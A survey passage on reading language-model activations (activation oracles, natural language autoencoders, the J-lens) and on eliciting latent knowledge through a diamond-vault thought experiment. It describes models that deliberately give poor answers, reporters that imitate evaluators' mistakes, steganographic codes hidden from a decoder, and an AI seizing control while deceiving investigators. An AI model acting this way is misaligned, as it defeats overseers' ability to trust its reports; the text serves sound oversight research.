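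In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained decoders, which they called activation oracles, on a wider mixture of about a million examples. Some examples came from Pan and colleagues. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. In the rest, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Researchers can produce this last type from any text without labelling it.

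The oracles were tested on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever saying it. When asked for the word, an oracle answered correctly 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracle's training had not included activations from any retrained model.

In another test, models learned facts about 100 invented people, and the oracles then received activations recorded while a model read only a person's name. The oracles for three open models correctly named details such as the person's favourite food about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. These scores are low, but they are good evidence that oracles can read some information from activations, because the facts were not in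 the prompt and the oracles came from copies of the models that had never learned them.

### Answers that come from somewhere else

Most uses of an oracle lack this safeguard. Suppose the vault's owner asks an oracle whether the predictor's activation represents the diamond as gone. The question itself suggests a theft, so the oracle could answer "yes" without using the activation.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that rewording the question shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10 points in either direction. In one test, a model deliberately gave poor answers to dangerous requests. The oracles scored differently when asked why the assistant had answered as it did than when asked whether it had done so out of ethical concern. For a request about getting past electronic locks,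 one oracle confidently gave an explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

An oracle can also answer from the surrounding text. Activations contain a lot of information about nearby words, and much of an oracle's training consists of recovering those words, so it can roughly reconstruct the text the model was processing and base its answer on that. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion and finds that it explains many apparent successes. The paper also reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that they made up details when pressed to be specific.

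In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the data from *LatentQA*. Many of its questions ask for details of a complicated prompt, and the activations may not contain those details, so the decoder learns to guess. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and ask about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change raised the overall score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

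Some failures were easier to correct. On a test for flattery, an oracle answered "no" so often that its accuracy was 50 percent, but the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUC of 0.83. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each item and kept only the items on which at least eight answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, though only 19.4 percent of the items remained. Filtering by agreement helps remove random guesses, but it would not remove an answer that the question suggests every time.

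Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *LatentQA*, now wants training answers to come from experiments. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) outlines a plan for the research organisation Transluce to write large numbers of small programs that test a model. One program might give the model the same tasks with and without a notice that it is being evaluated, and measure any drop in quality. A second model would learn to predict the results. Running a program provides the correct answer, so nobody has to guess it from a text. However, Steinhardt's examples mostly concern how a model behaves under different conditions, and correctly predicting behaviour does not necessarily show what a particular activation means.

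### From activation to text and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, published in May 2026, describes an activation without needing a question about it. It consists of two language models. A verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. The reconstructor receives only the text, so if ĥ is close to h, the text must carry information about h.

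Both models start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with h inserted in place of one token, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It processes the description, and a learned linear map, plus a constant, converts its activation at the last token into ĥ. Training tries to minimise the squared error:

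L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary supervised learning, with texts as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the versions that Anthropic released for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the reconstructor turns each one into a ĥ. Descriptions whose ĥ is closer to the original activation earn a higher reward, and training makes them more likely.

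Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Suppose there are just two activations:

| Situation | h | Text z | ĥ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present | (1, 0) | "The diamond is on the pedestal" | (0.8, 0.3) |
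| Diamond stolen | (0, 1) | "The diamond is gone" | (0.3, 0.8) |

The average activation is (0.5, 0.5), and each h has a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. Each reconstruction has a squared error of 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. The FVE is therefore 1 − 0.13/0.5 = 0.74.

Suppose the verbalizer swaps the two sentences, so that it writes "The diamond is gone" whenever the diamond is present. If the reconstructor learns the swap too, ĥ stays the same and the FVE is still 0.74, although every sentence is false. All 24 dictionaries for the vault's four states would pass this test equally well, since each gives every state its own sentence. A unique string of nonsense for each activation would also pass.

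The text stays meaningful because of how training starts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Opus never received the activations, so its lists were educated guesses. This warm start gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving too far from its initial way of writing. In some early runs without the warm start, the FVE rose while the text turned into gibberish.

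Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation. A number plate likewise identifies a car without describing it. A result from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, fits this argument. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

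### A planned rhyme and replies in Russian

The descriptions could still be true, and researchers can check this by acting on them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times.

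They then edited this text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations. They scaled the difference between the two and added it to the model's real activation at the line break. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

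The edit worked about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it did change Claude Haiku 3.5's when done at a layer known to be involved in its planning. The results suggest that the text captured something the model was using. But since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the edit might have just made that word more likely, with no plan involved. The group's experiment with an edit about rewards avoids this problem.

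In the other case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language, and nobody could explain why. In one conversation, the verbalizer's text referred to Russian long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They examined five such conversations, each with a different reply language, and found that the text repeatedly mentioned that language but hardly ever any other foreign language.

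The model seemed to treat these users as native speakers of another language on very thin evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This is stronger support than a plausible description, because the faulty data existed independently of the verbalizer. It also shows an advantage over oracles, since few people would have thought to ask one whether the model took the user for a Russian. However, one success does not show how often such leads are right.

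### False details

Even useful descriptions contain made-up details. Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the example of a description that quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that was not in the text the model had read. Anthropic's researchers therefore rely on the descriptions' themes rather than on single claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check its claims against what the model had read. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most false claims were still related to the subject. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention.

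Claims were also more likely to be true when the verbalizer produced them at several of the last ten tokens of a text. Deleting a single true claim worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a single false one, but the results were too noisy to tell whether any particular claim was true.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though true claims help more. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, and found that the texts contained more unsupported claims and more writing defects as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with the FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96.

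They also examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76 and 93 percent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. This is a strict standard, because a claim about the model's own processing might be true without any support in the source. However, another language model that received only the description picked the true continuation of the source from ten candidates at least 96.6 percent of the time.

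One example helps explain how both can be true. The source text gave a musician's stage name and real name. The description gave several different made-up names as the real one, but it correctly indicated that the text ended by stating the musician's real name. A reconstructor can use that information even though each name is wrong.

A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a judge that rewarded claims it could verify from the text and penalised those it could show to be false. Using the judge for a short final phase of training made the checkable claims much more accurate, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The judge also can't check claims about what the model planned or suspected, which matter most to someone investigating it. The confabulation study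 has the same limit, since it covers only claims about the input.

### Looking for hidden codes

The two models might also develop a private code in which, for example, the order of the paragraphs carries information that no reader would notice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by shuffling the text's points, paraphrasing it or translating it into French before passing it to the reconstructor. These changes should preserve the text's meaning, and each lowered the FVE only slightly. The drop did not grow during training. Condensing the text to a few sentences or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

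This is good evidence that the reconstructor relies on what the words mean and not on exact wording or layout. But the verbalizer could still be using a code built from the meanings themselves. If it writes "The diamond is gone" whenever the diamond is present, translating the sentence into French leaves it false and equally useful to the reconstructor.

### Words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's interpretability team has also developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which needs less compute and also guided the probes on the maze-solving models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the tool, which estimates which tokens an activation would tend to make the model produce, now or later. The J-lens gives only a ranked list of words, so its output cannot contain a made-up story.

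Suppose someone slightly increases one entry of an activation at layer ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the last layer's activation, both at that token and at later ones. A table called the Jacobian records how much each entry of the last layer's activation changes for each entry at layer ℓ. The team calculated these tables for a thousand texts and averaged them over texts and positions to get one table, J, for each layer. The lens is then:

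lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Multiplying h by J estimates h's effect on the last layer. The function norm rescales the result. W, the table the model normally applies to its last activation, turns the rescaled result into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the vault example, if each unit of the third entry adds 2 to the score for "blocked" on average, then the value 2.0 adds 4 before rescaling. Averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text and leaves the model's general tendency to use a word.

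In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70 percent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent for Haiku 4.5. These results are much better evidence that a model uses a representation than a fluent description alone.

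However, the lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two words that the reader has to connect. It also doesn't show how concepts are related. If the list for the vault's predictor contained "diamond", "thief" and "camera", the owner would not know whether the predictor represented a theft, a failed attempt or a film about one. Some lists make no sense to people, especially those from roughly the first third of the layers.

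Dimofte and colleagues also used the lens in place of a probe, taking the direction word it ranked highest as the prediction. At the layers where direction words were most prominent, the lens identified which of four moves came next 26.6 percent of the time for GPT-OSS-20B and 33.2 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, compared with 25 percent by chance. The group's linear probes found the next move in the activations more often, reaching 80 percent for GPT-OSS-20B at the most prominent positions and 50.3 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

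*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) proposes a method for handling longer phrases. The method generates candidate phrases from the source text and a clue about their first token, computes a direction for each, and compares these directions with the activation. This extends the vocabulary, but the method can find only phrases that are among the candidates.

### Content without a ready phrase

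Such readings miss some of what a model uses. In the clearest example, Claude continued a passage whose lines all broke at about the same width. It broke its own lines in the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at twenty positions and the model answered 46. They then swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The answer changed to 65, but the same swap did not affect where the model broke its lines.

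The missing content was a number, which is easy to put into words. The model seems to have kept the count in a form suited to breaking lines, and converted it into a form suited to speech only when a task required it. The part of an activation that the lens can express, which the team calls the J-space, never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance. Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked Claude from using the J-space, it could still speak fluently and recall simple facts but lost more complex abilities. A video predictor might likewise use "the lens is covered" only in routine calculations about the picture, in which case a list of words could omit it.

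Natural language autoencoders have a much larger vocabulary and reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. But the FVE does not measure how much of the content someone could learn by reading the description, because the reconstructor can fill in a great deal by itself. Given that a passage is about Korean history, for example, it can predict many other properties of the activation that the description never mentions.

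Bazzani and Mossing suggest several reasons why a description might omit something. The information may be absent from the activation, or it may contribute so little to the reconstruction that the verbalizer uses its limited space for something else. The verbalizer may also need more training. In Qwen3-8B, they found that descriptions of activations became less informative about a book's historical period after the early part of training, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Mentions of plausible techniques for solving mathematics problems also declined. People have words for both, so these losses probably come from what the training rewards.

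A true description can earn no extra reward even when the reconstructor is as good as possible. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that correctly says "one of the first two" rules out half of the possibilities. But the average of those two is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four, so the best single guess and its expected squared error are the same with or without the description. Lek and colleagues instead give the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and reward descriptions that help it remove the noise. A partial description then helps because it can exclude candidates that the noisy copy leaves open. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

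Reading only one layer can also miss content that an ordinary word could name. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the verbalizer revealed six of the secret words, including "moon" and "ship", more often when it received an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had been trained only on a later one.

Verbalizers sometimes express information that the model itself does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen was with either source, using the text alone. The descriptions therefore revealed information that Qwen had failed to report, but a better reader could have found it in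 the text.

It is still unknown whether some content has no adequate description in any human language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour might be unable to put the trigger into words, even though other methods could detect it. They have not found this to be an obstacle in their own investigations, but those investigations might not reveal it, because a verbalizer still produces text when it has no suitable phrase. It may use a familiar phrase that fits only roughly, as it did when it named the wrong Korean source. A verbalizer for the vault could write "the diamond is on the pedestal" for a state that actually represents "the camera will show a diamond". The warm start would do little to prevent this if its descriptions came from someone who had seen only the video.

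## Training a model to report what another model knows

A verbalizer trained on descriptions of the vault's video may learn to describe the video rather than the room. Christiano and colleagues analysed this danger in 2021 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical AI safety research. They asked how to train a reporter, a component that takes the predictor's internal state and a question such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and gives the answer that the predictor's information supports.

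The obvious method is to train the reporter on questions that people can answer. A weak AI system operates the vault using plans simple enough for people to follow. It sometimes tampers with the camera, but only in ways that people notice, so they can label every case correctly. Researchers hope the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger system carries out plans that nobody can follow.

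### Two reporters that pass the same training

Christiano and colleagues tested this hope on an imaginary case in which the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with probabilities that describe how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. A person's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space.

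The reporter that people want is a direct translator. It looks through the points until it finds the diamond and then converts the result into the person's terms. But training could also produce a human simulator, which takes only the video and the planned actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two give these answers when someone asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal:

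| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a picture, which then slips | A diamond, then the edge of the picture | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | A diamond | No | Yes |
| It stays where it is, behind a picture of an empty pedestal | An empty pedestal | Yes | No |

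People can label the first three cases, and both reporters get them right. The reporters give different answers only in the last two, which people would label incorrectly. If the training data included a few such cases with the wrong labels, training would favour the human simulator, which makes the same mistakes as the people who labelled the data.

Christiano has also stated the difference in symbols. In a person's model of the world, s is a possible state of affairs, P(s) is its probability, and O(s) is the footage it would produce. A person who sees footage ω considers only the states that would produce it, and answers the question q on that basis:

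human answer = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Suppose the person considers three possible states: the diamond is there and the lens is clear (probability 0.90), the diamond is gone and the lens is clear (0.09), or the diamond is gone and a picture of it covers the lens (0.01). Footage of a diamond rules out the second state. The probability that the diamond is there becomes 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01) = 0.989, so the person answers "yes".

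The machine has its own states s′, with probabilities P′(s′) and footage O′(s′). To get from these to an answer that a person can understand, the reporter needs a correspondence c, which turns each machine state into one of the person's states:

intended answer = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

The machine's model may include details that the person's model leaves out, so it could assign a theft a probability close to 1 from the same footage. The correspondence c would pass that conclusion on to the person. A human simulator, which gives the answer the person would give, doesn't need c. If c is very complicated and the person's model is fairly simple, training that favours simple solutions will favour the human simulator. Christiano thought this plausible but was not very confident, since nobody has measured how complicated c or the person's model is.

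### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for remedies through a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter and a breaker describes a conceivable world where it would still produce a human simulator. One such world, however unlikely, defeats the proposal, because they want a method that works no matter how the predictor reasons. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to play. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results* (ELK is short for "eliciting latent knowledge"). ARC had a counterexample for each of the main approaches, including those that won prizes.

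A builder might begin by improving the labels. One person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person, who only watches. The operator then writes the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, and training penalises it.

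However, training could then produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter would answer every training question correctly and still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, and the operator could use it to design harder cases. But automatic training may give the predictor some knowledge far more efficiently than any process that people can follow. In that case, the best-informed person that the reporter could imitate would still know less than the predictor.

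A builder could also keep the same labels and penalise complexity. This should favour the direct translator, at least when the predictor is small, because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator only has to define the concepts in the question. But as the predictor grows, the model of human reasoning stays the same size and the translation may get longer. If the predictor represents the room as atoms, for example, the translator has to work out which atoms make up a diamond or a person. At some point the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

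The builder could also penalise a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The predictor works out the events that lead to the final video before it computes the video itself. A direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, but a human simulator has to wait for the video.

The breaker replies with the example of a careful thief who first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has computed that the rigging succeeds, it has enough information to conclude that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. A reporter could therefore finish sooner by answering "yes" as soon as it has established either that the diamond will be there or that people will think so. The penalty would favor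 this reporter, even though its answer would be wrong if the thief then took the diamond.

Christiano and colleagues considered penalties on computing time more promising, because the direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. They could not rule out that some clever set of training questions would make the translator the faster option.

Several entrants in the prize contest proposed rewarding reporters that give different answers to identical videos. In the example with three states, footage of a diamond is misleading in 1.1 percent of cases (0.01 / 0.91). If these probabilities are right, a direct translator answers "no" in those cases, while a human simulator always answers "yes", so the reward should favour the translator.

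But a reporter can earn this reward without translating anything. It can use the predictor's activations as a random seed (an arbitrary number that determines a sequence of apparently random choices) to pick one of the states that fit the video. Such a reporter would also answer "no" 1.1 percent of the time, but not in the cases where somebody had stolen the diamond. Its answers would vary exactly as much as the translator's, so a reward for variety alone could not distinguish them.

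A natural fix is to reward answers that are useful as well as varied. A second AI system tries to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and the reporter is rewarded when the guesses are accurate. If the second system has limited computing power, it would struggle to decode answers generated from a random seed. The reporter could still cheat through steganography, hiding a message in something that looks innocent. For example, "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "Yes, it's still there" give the same answer, but the choice between them could carry information about the activations.

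The builder can block this by allowing only short answers from a fixed list and checking that they are consistent. The reporter would then have to encode its message in answers about facts that the video doesn't settle. One such fact is whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter might answer that question falsely because doing so was the best way to send the message. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to proposals that could be defeated only in this way, since it isn't clear that a reporter could do this efficiently.

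One entrant, Sam Marks, proposed a test that needs no second system. Suppose a thief repeatedly raises a screen in front of the camera, twice as fast each time. On the first nine attempts the screen is visible for a moment, but on the tenth it goes up between two frames. Very little changes in the room between the ninth and tenth attempts, and the direct translator answers "no" both times, while the human simulator switches from "no" to "yes". Training could penalise reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's activations barely change. But similar activations need not represent similar situations. If the predictor stored its information as sentences, adding the word "not" would barely change the activations even though they would now describe a very different situation, and an honest reporter's answer would have to jump.

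Other entrants suggested training the reporter early, while the predictor is still simple and direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. As the predictor improves, the reporter would need only small updates. Many machine-learning researchers similarly think that a system that learns honesty early will keep it, because staying honest takes less change than becoming dishonest. This could fail if the predictor adopts a quite different way of modelling the world. The reporter would then need new definitions, and simulating a human's answers about the new part might be easier to learn. The reporter could end up honest about whatever the predictor represents in the old way while imitating people on the rest.

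These counterexamples show that the methods could fail, but give little evidence of how likely they are to fail in practice. Many depend on direct translation being slower or more complicated than imitating a person. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 percent chance that a solution exists for even the worst case, and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year.

### A theorem about feedback

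In June 2026, Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a formal version of the central worry in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They used causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for decisions (the choices an agent makes) and utilities (what training rewards). An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent sees that variable when it decides.

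In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from a report that gives temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, but nobody measures it directly, so it is latent (unobserved) for the developers. The developers' feedback therefore cannot depend directly on sunshine, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the utility.

Friedl and colleagues define the other terms as follows:

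- A truthful answer gives the variable's actual value.
- An honest answer gives the value that is most probable in the agent's own model, given what the agent observes.
- A robustly capable agent behaves optimally under every change of circumstances that the diagram allows, such as a wind gauge that jams.
- An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most probable. It is the human simulator, except that the evaluator need not be a person.

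An honest answer can be false. Suppose a football referee relies on assistants who are right 99 percent of the time. If they wrongly report that a player is offside and the referee repeats this, the decision is honest but not truthful. The first result gives conditions under which honest and truthful answers are the same. If an agent's observations are enough to identify the right answer, then above some level of capability its best guess is always correct. This suggests that developers could train for honesty by rewarding true answers.

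If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent becomes an evaluation simulator, because reproducing the mistakes earns more reward. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may still produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

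Suppose an engineer labels simple programs, all accurately, to train a system to judge whether code is correct. On these programs, "Is this code correct?" and "Would the engineer call this code correct?" have the same answers, so an agent that answers the first question and an agent that answers the second both earn full reward. They disagree on a program with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice.

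The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that such training may fail, and it applies only to strategies that don't favour any agent over others that perform equally well. Real training does favour some agents, for instance those that are simpler in certain ways, though nobody has shown that it favours honest ones. Developers could also use information about what happens inside the agent, and Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability tools as a direction for future work. So the result doesn't rule out reading a model's knowledge. If anything, it strengthens the case for examining a model's internals, because it shows that checking answers is not enough.

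Economists can get people to reveal private information in some settings. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. But the auctioneer has to hand over the object to the winner each time. Friedl and colleagues point out that a reporter has to remain honest after training, when nobody rewards individual answers.

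The results assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that the agent is right about what it observes. The first result and the one about predictable mistakes also require that an answer affect only the agent's reward, which is unrealistic when people act on the answers. The result about perfect feedback does not need that condition. This problem arises even though the proof gives both sides the same concepts, so unfamiliar machine concepts are an additional problem. Friedl and colleagues ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model.

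### ARC's change of direction

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer works mainly on training reporters. In late 2022, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* set out a three-step plan for eliciting latent knowledge. Researchers would define mathematically what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour, find explanations for important behaviours, and then check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens for the reason the explanation gives.

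In the vault example, the explanation for the predictor forecasting a diamond on ordinary days would be that light from a real diamond reaches the lens. If the predictor then forecast a diamond for some other reason, an alarm would go off. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The owner would not need to know what any part of the activation means, only that the usual explanation does not account for this forecast.

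The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the center's researchers, describes this part of the plan as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture, and the researcher cannot say how it would work. ARC now concentrates on the earlier step of explaining why networks perform well. It tries to estimate a network's average behaviour by analysing its weights instead of running it on many examples. For one simple type of network with random weights and random inputs, this method is more efficient than running examples.

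The same account gives a reason to watch a network during training and not only afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer could learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore hopes to record each piece of structure as training adds it.

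Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that every computational phenomenon probably has a good explanation, and bets that finding one is not much harder than producing the phenomenon. He gives this bet a less than even chance of being right, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In replies to readers, he writes that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks. This doesn't mean that researchers know nothing about such networks, because ARC's standard for an explanation is demanding.

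Part of the vault problem would remain even if ARC's tools could estimate the probability that something would look badly wrong if people investigated an incident. This estimate should rise when an AI system tries to seize control, even if nobody has seen such an attempt before. But it need not rise if the system would also deceive the investigators. Christiano says that to cover that case, researchers would have to define what they care about in terms of the causes of their observations, not just the observations themselves. Similarly, the vault's owner wants to know about the diamond that normally causes the picture, and a forecast of what an inspector would see is only a partial substitute.

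### Whether machines form the same concepts

If the predictor's concepts are much like people's, the correspondence c could be short, and a preference for simple reporters might be enough to produce a translator. If its concepts are very different, c could be long or might not exist for some questions.

John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the main argument for expecting different learners to form similar concepts. A gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything that matters about it at a distance depends on a few summaries, such as temperature and pressure. The hypothesis is that the world contains many such summaries, and that very different learners will find the same ones because these summaries are efficient. A diamond is a plausible example, since its location and shape affect what a camera records, while the vibrations of its individual atoms hardly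 matter.

Even if this is right, people may not be able to understand every concept a machine uses. A situation may have several efficient summaries, and which ones a system learns will depend on its task. For example, "a diamond appears on the screen" and "there is a diamond in the room" are both useful for predicting videos.

Chess provides some evidence that AI systems converge on human concepts. AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between its internal representations and concepts that human players use. This is better evidence than similar findings in language models, which could have picked up human concepts from human text. However, chess has a small board and fixed rules, so AlphaZero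 did not have to discover what the pieces were.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version of the idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They suggested that as AI models improve, their representations become more alike, even when some learn from text and others from images, because all of them reflect the same world. To test this, they gave pictures to image models and the pictures' captions to language models, then compared which items each model represented as similar. For each item, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the fraction that matched, so three matches gave a score of 0.3.

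Better language models agreed more with image models, but the highest average score was only about 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01 with roughly a thousand items, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap reflects mostly noise or major differences.

Later tests gave mixed results. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the representations of different text models without any examples of the same text represented in both. At best, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the correct ones, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This is encouraging because it suggests that real representations may be irregular enough for one dictionary to fit best, whereas the vault's four states were so symmetrical that several dictionaries fitted equally well. But all of these models had learned from human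 writing, and nobody has a similar set of vectors for a person's concepts.

In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger models can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, the convergence in the overall arrangement of representations mostly disappeared, though models still tended to have the same items as close neighbours. Two models could therefore both place a photograph of a diamond near one of a sapphire, even if their representations were arranged differently overall.

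There is also evidence that a model can predict well without forming the concepts people would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planets orbiting a sun. It learned to predict each planet's next position from lists of positions. The simulation followed Newton's laws, and the network's predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had not seen.

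Vafa and colleagues then tested the network on a new task, calculating the force on a planet. A physicist who understands planetary motion in Newton's terms can learn to do this from a few examples. They trained the network further on a small set of correct forces, but it predicted others poorly. When they searched for a formula that summarised its predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the set of solar systems they used. They concluded that the network relied on separate rules of thumb rather than one compact model.

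Their general method, the inductive bias probe, doesn't look at activations at all. It tests which situations a network treats as the same when it learns something new. The researchers choose a model of the world, such as the positions of pieces on a board, and give each state a random label of 0 or 1. They train the network on a few labelled examples, record its predictions for other inputs, and repeat this with many different labellings. They then calculate two scores:

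- Respecting state: how often the network makes the same prediction for two inputs that lead to the same state.
- Distinguishing state: how often it makes different predictions for two inputs that lead to different states.

Both are necessary, because a network that always predicts 1 gets a perfect score for respecting state and zero for distinguishing it.

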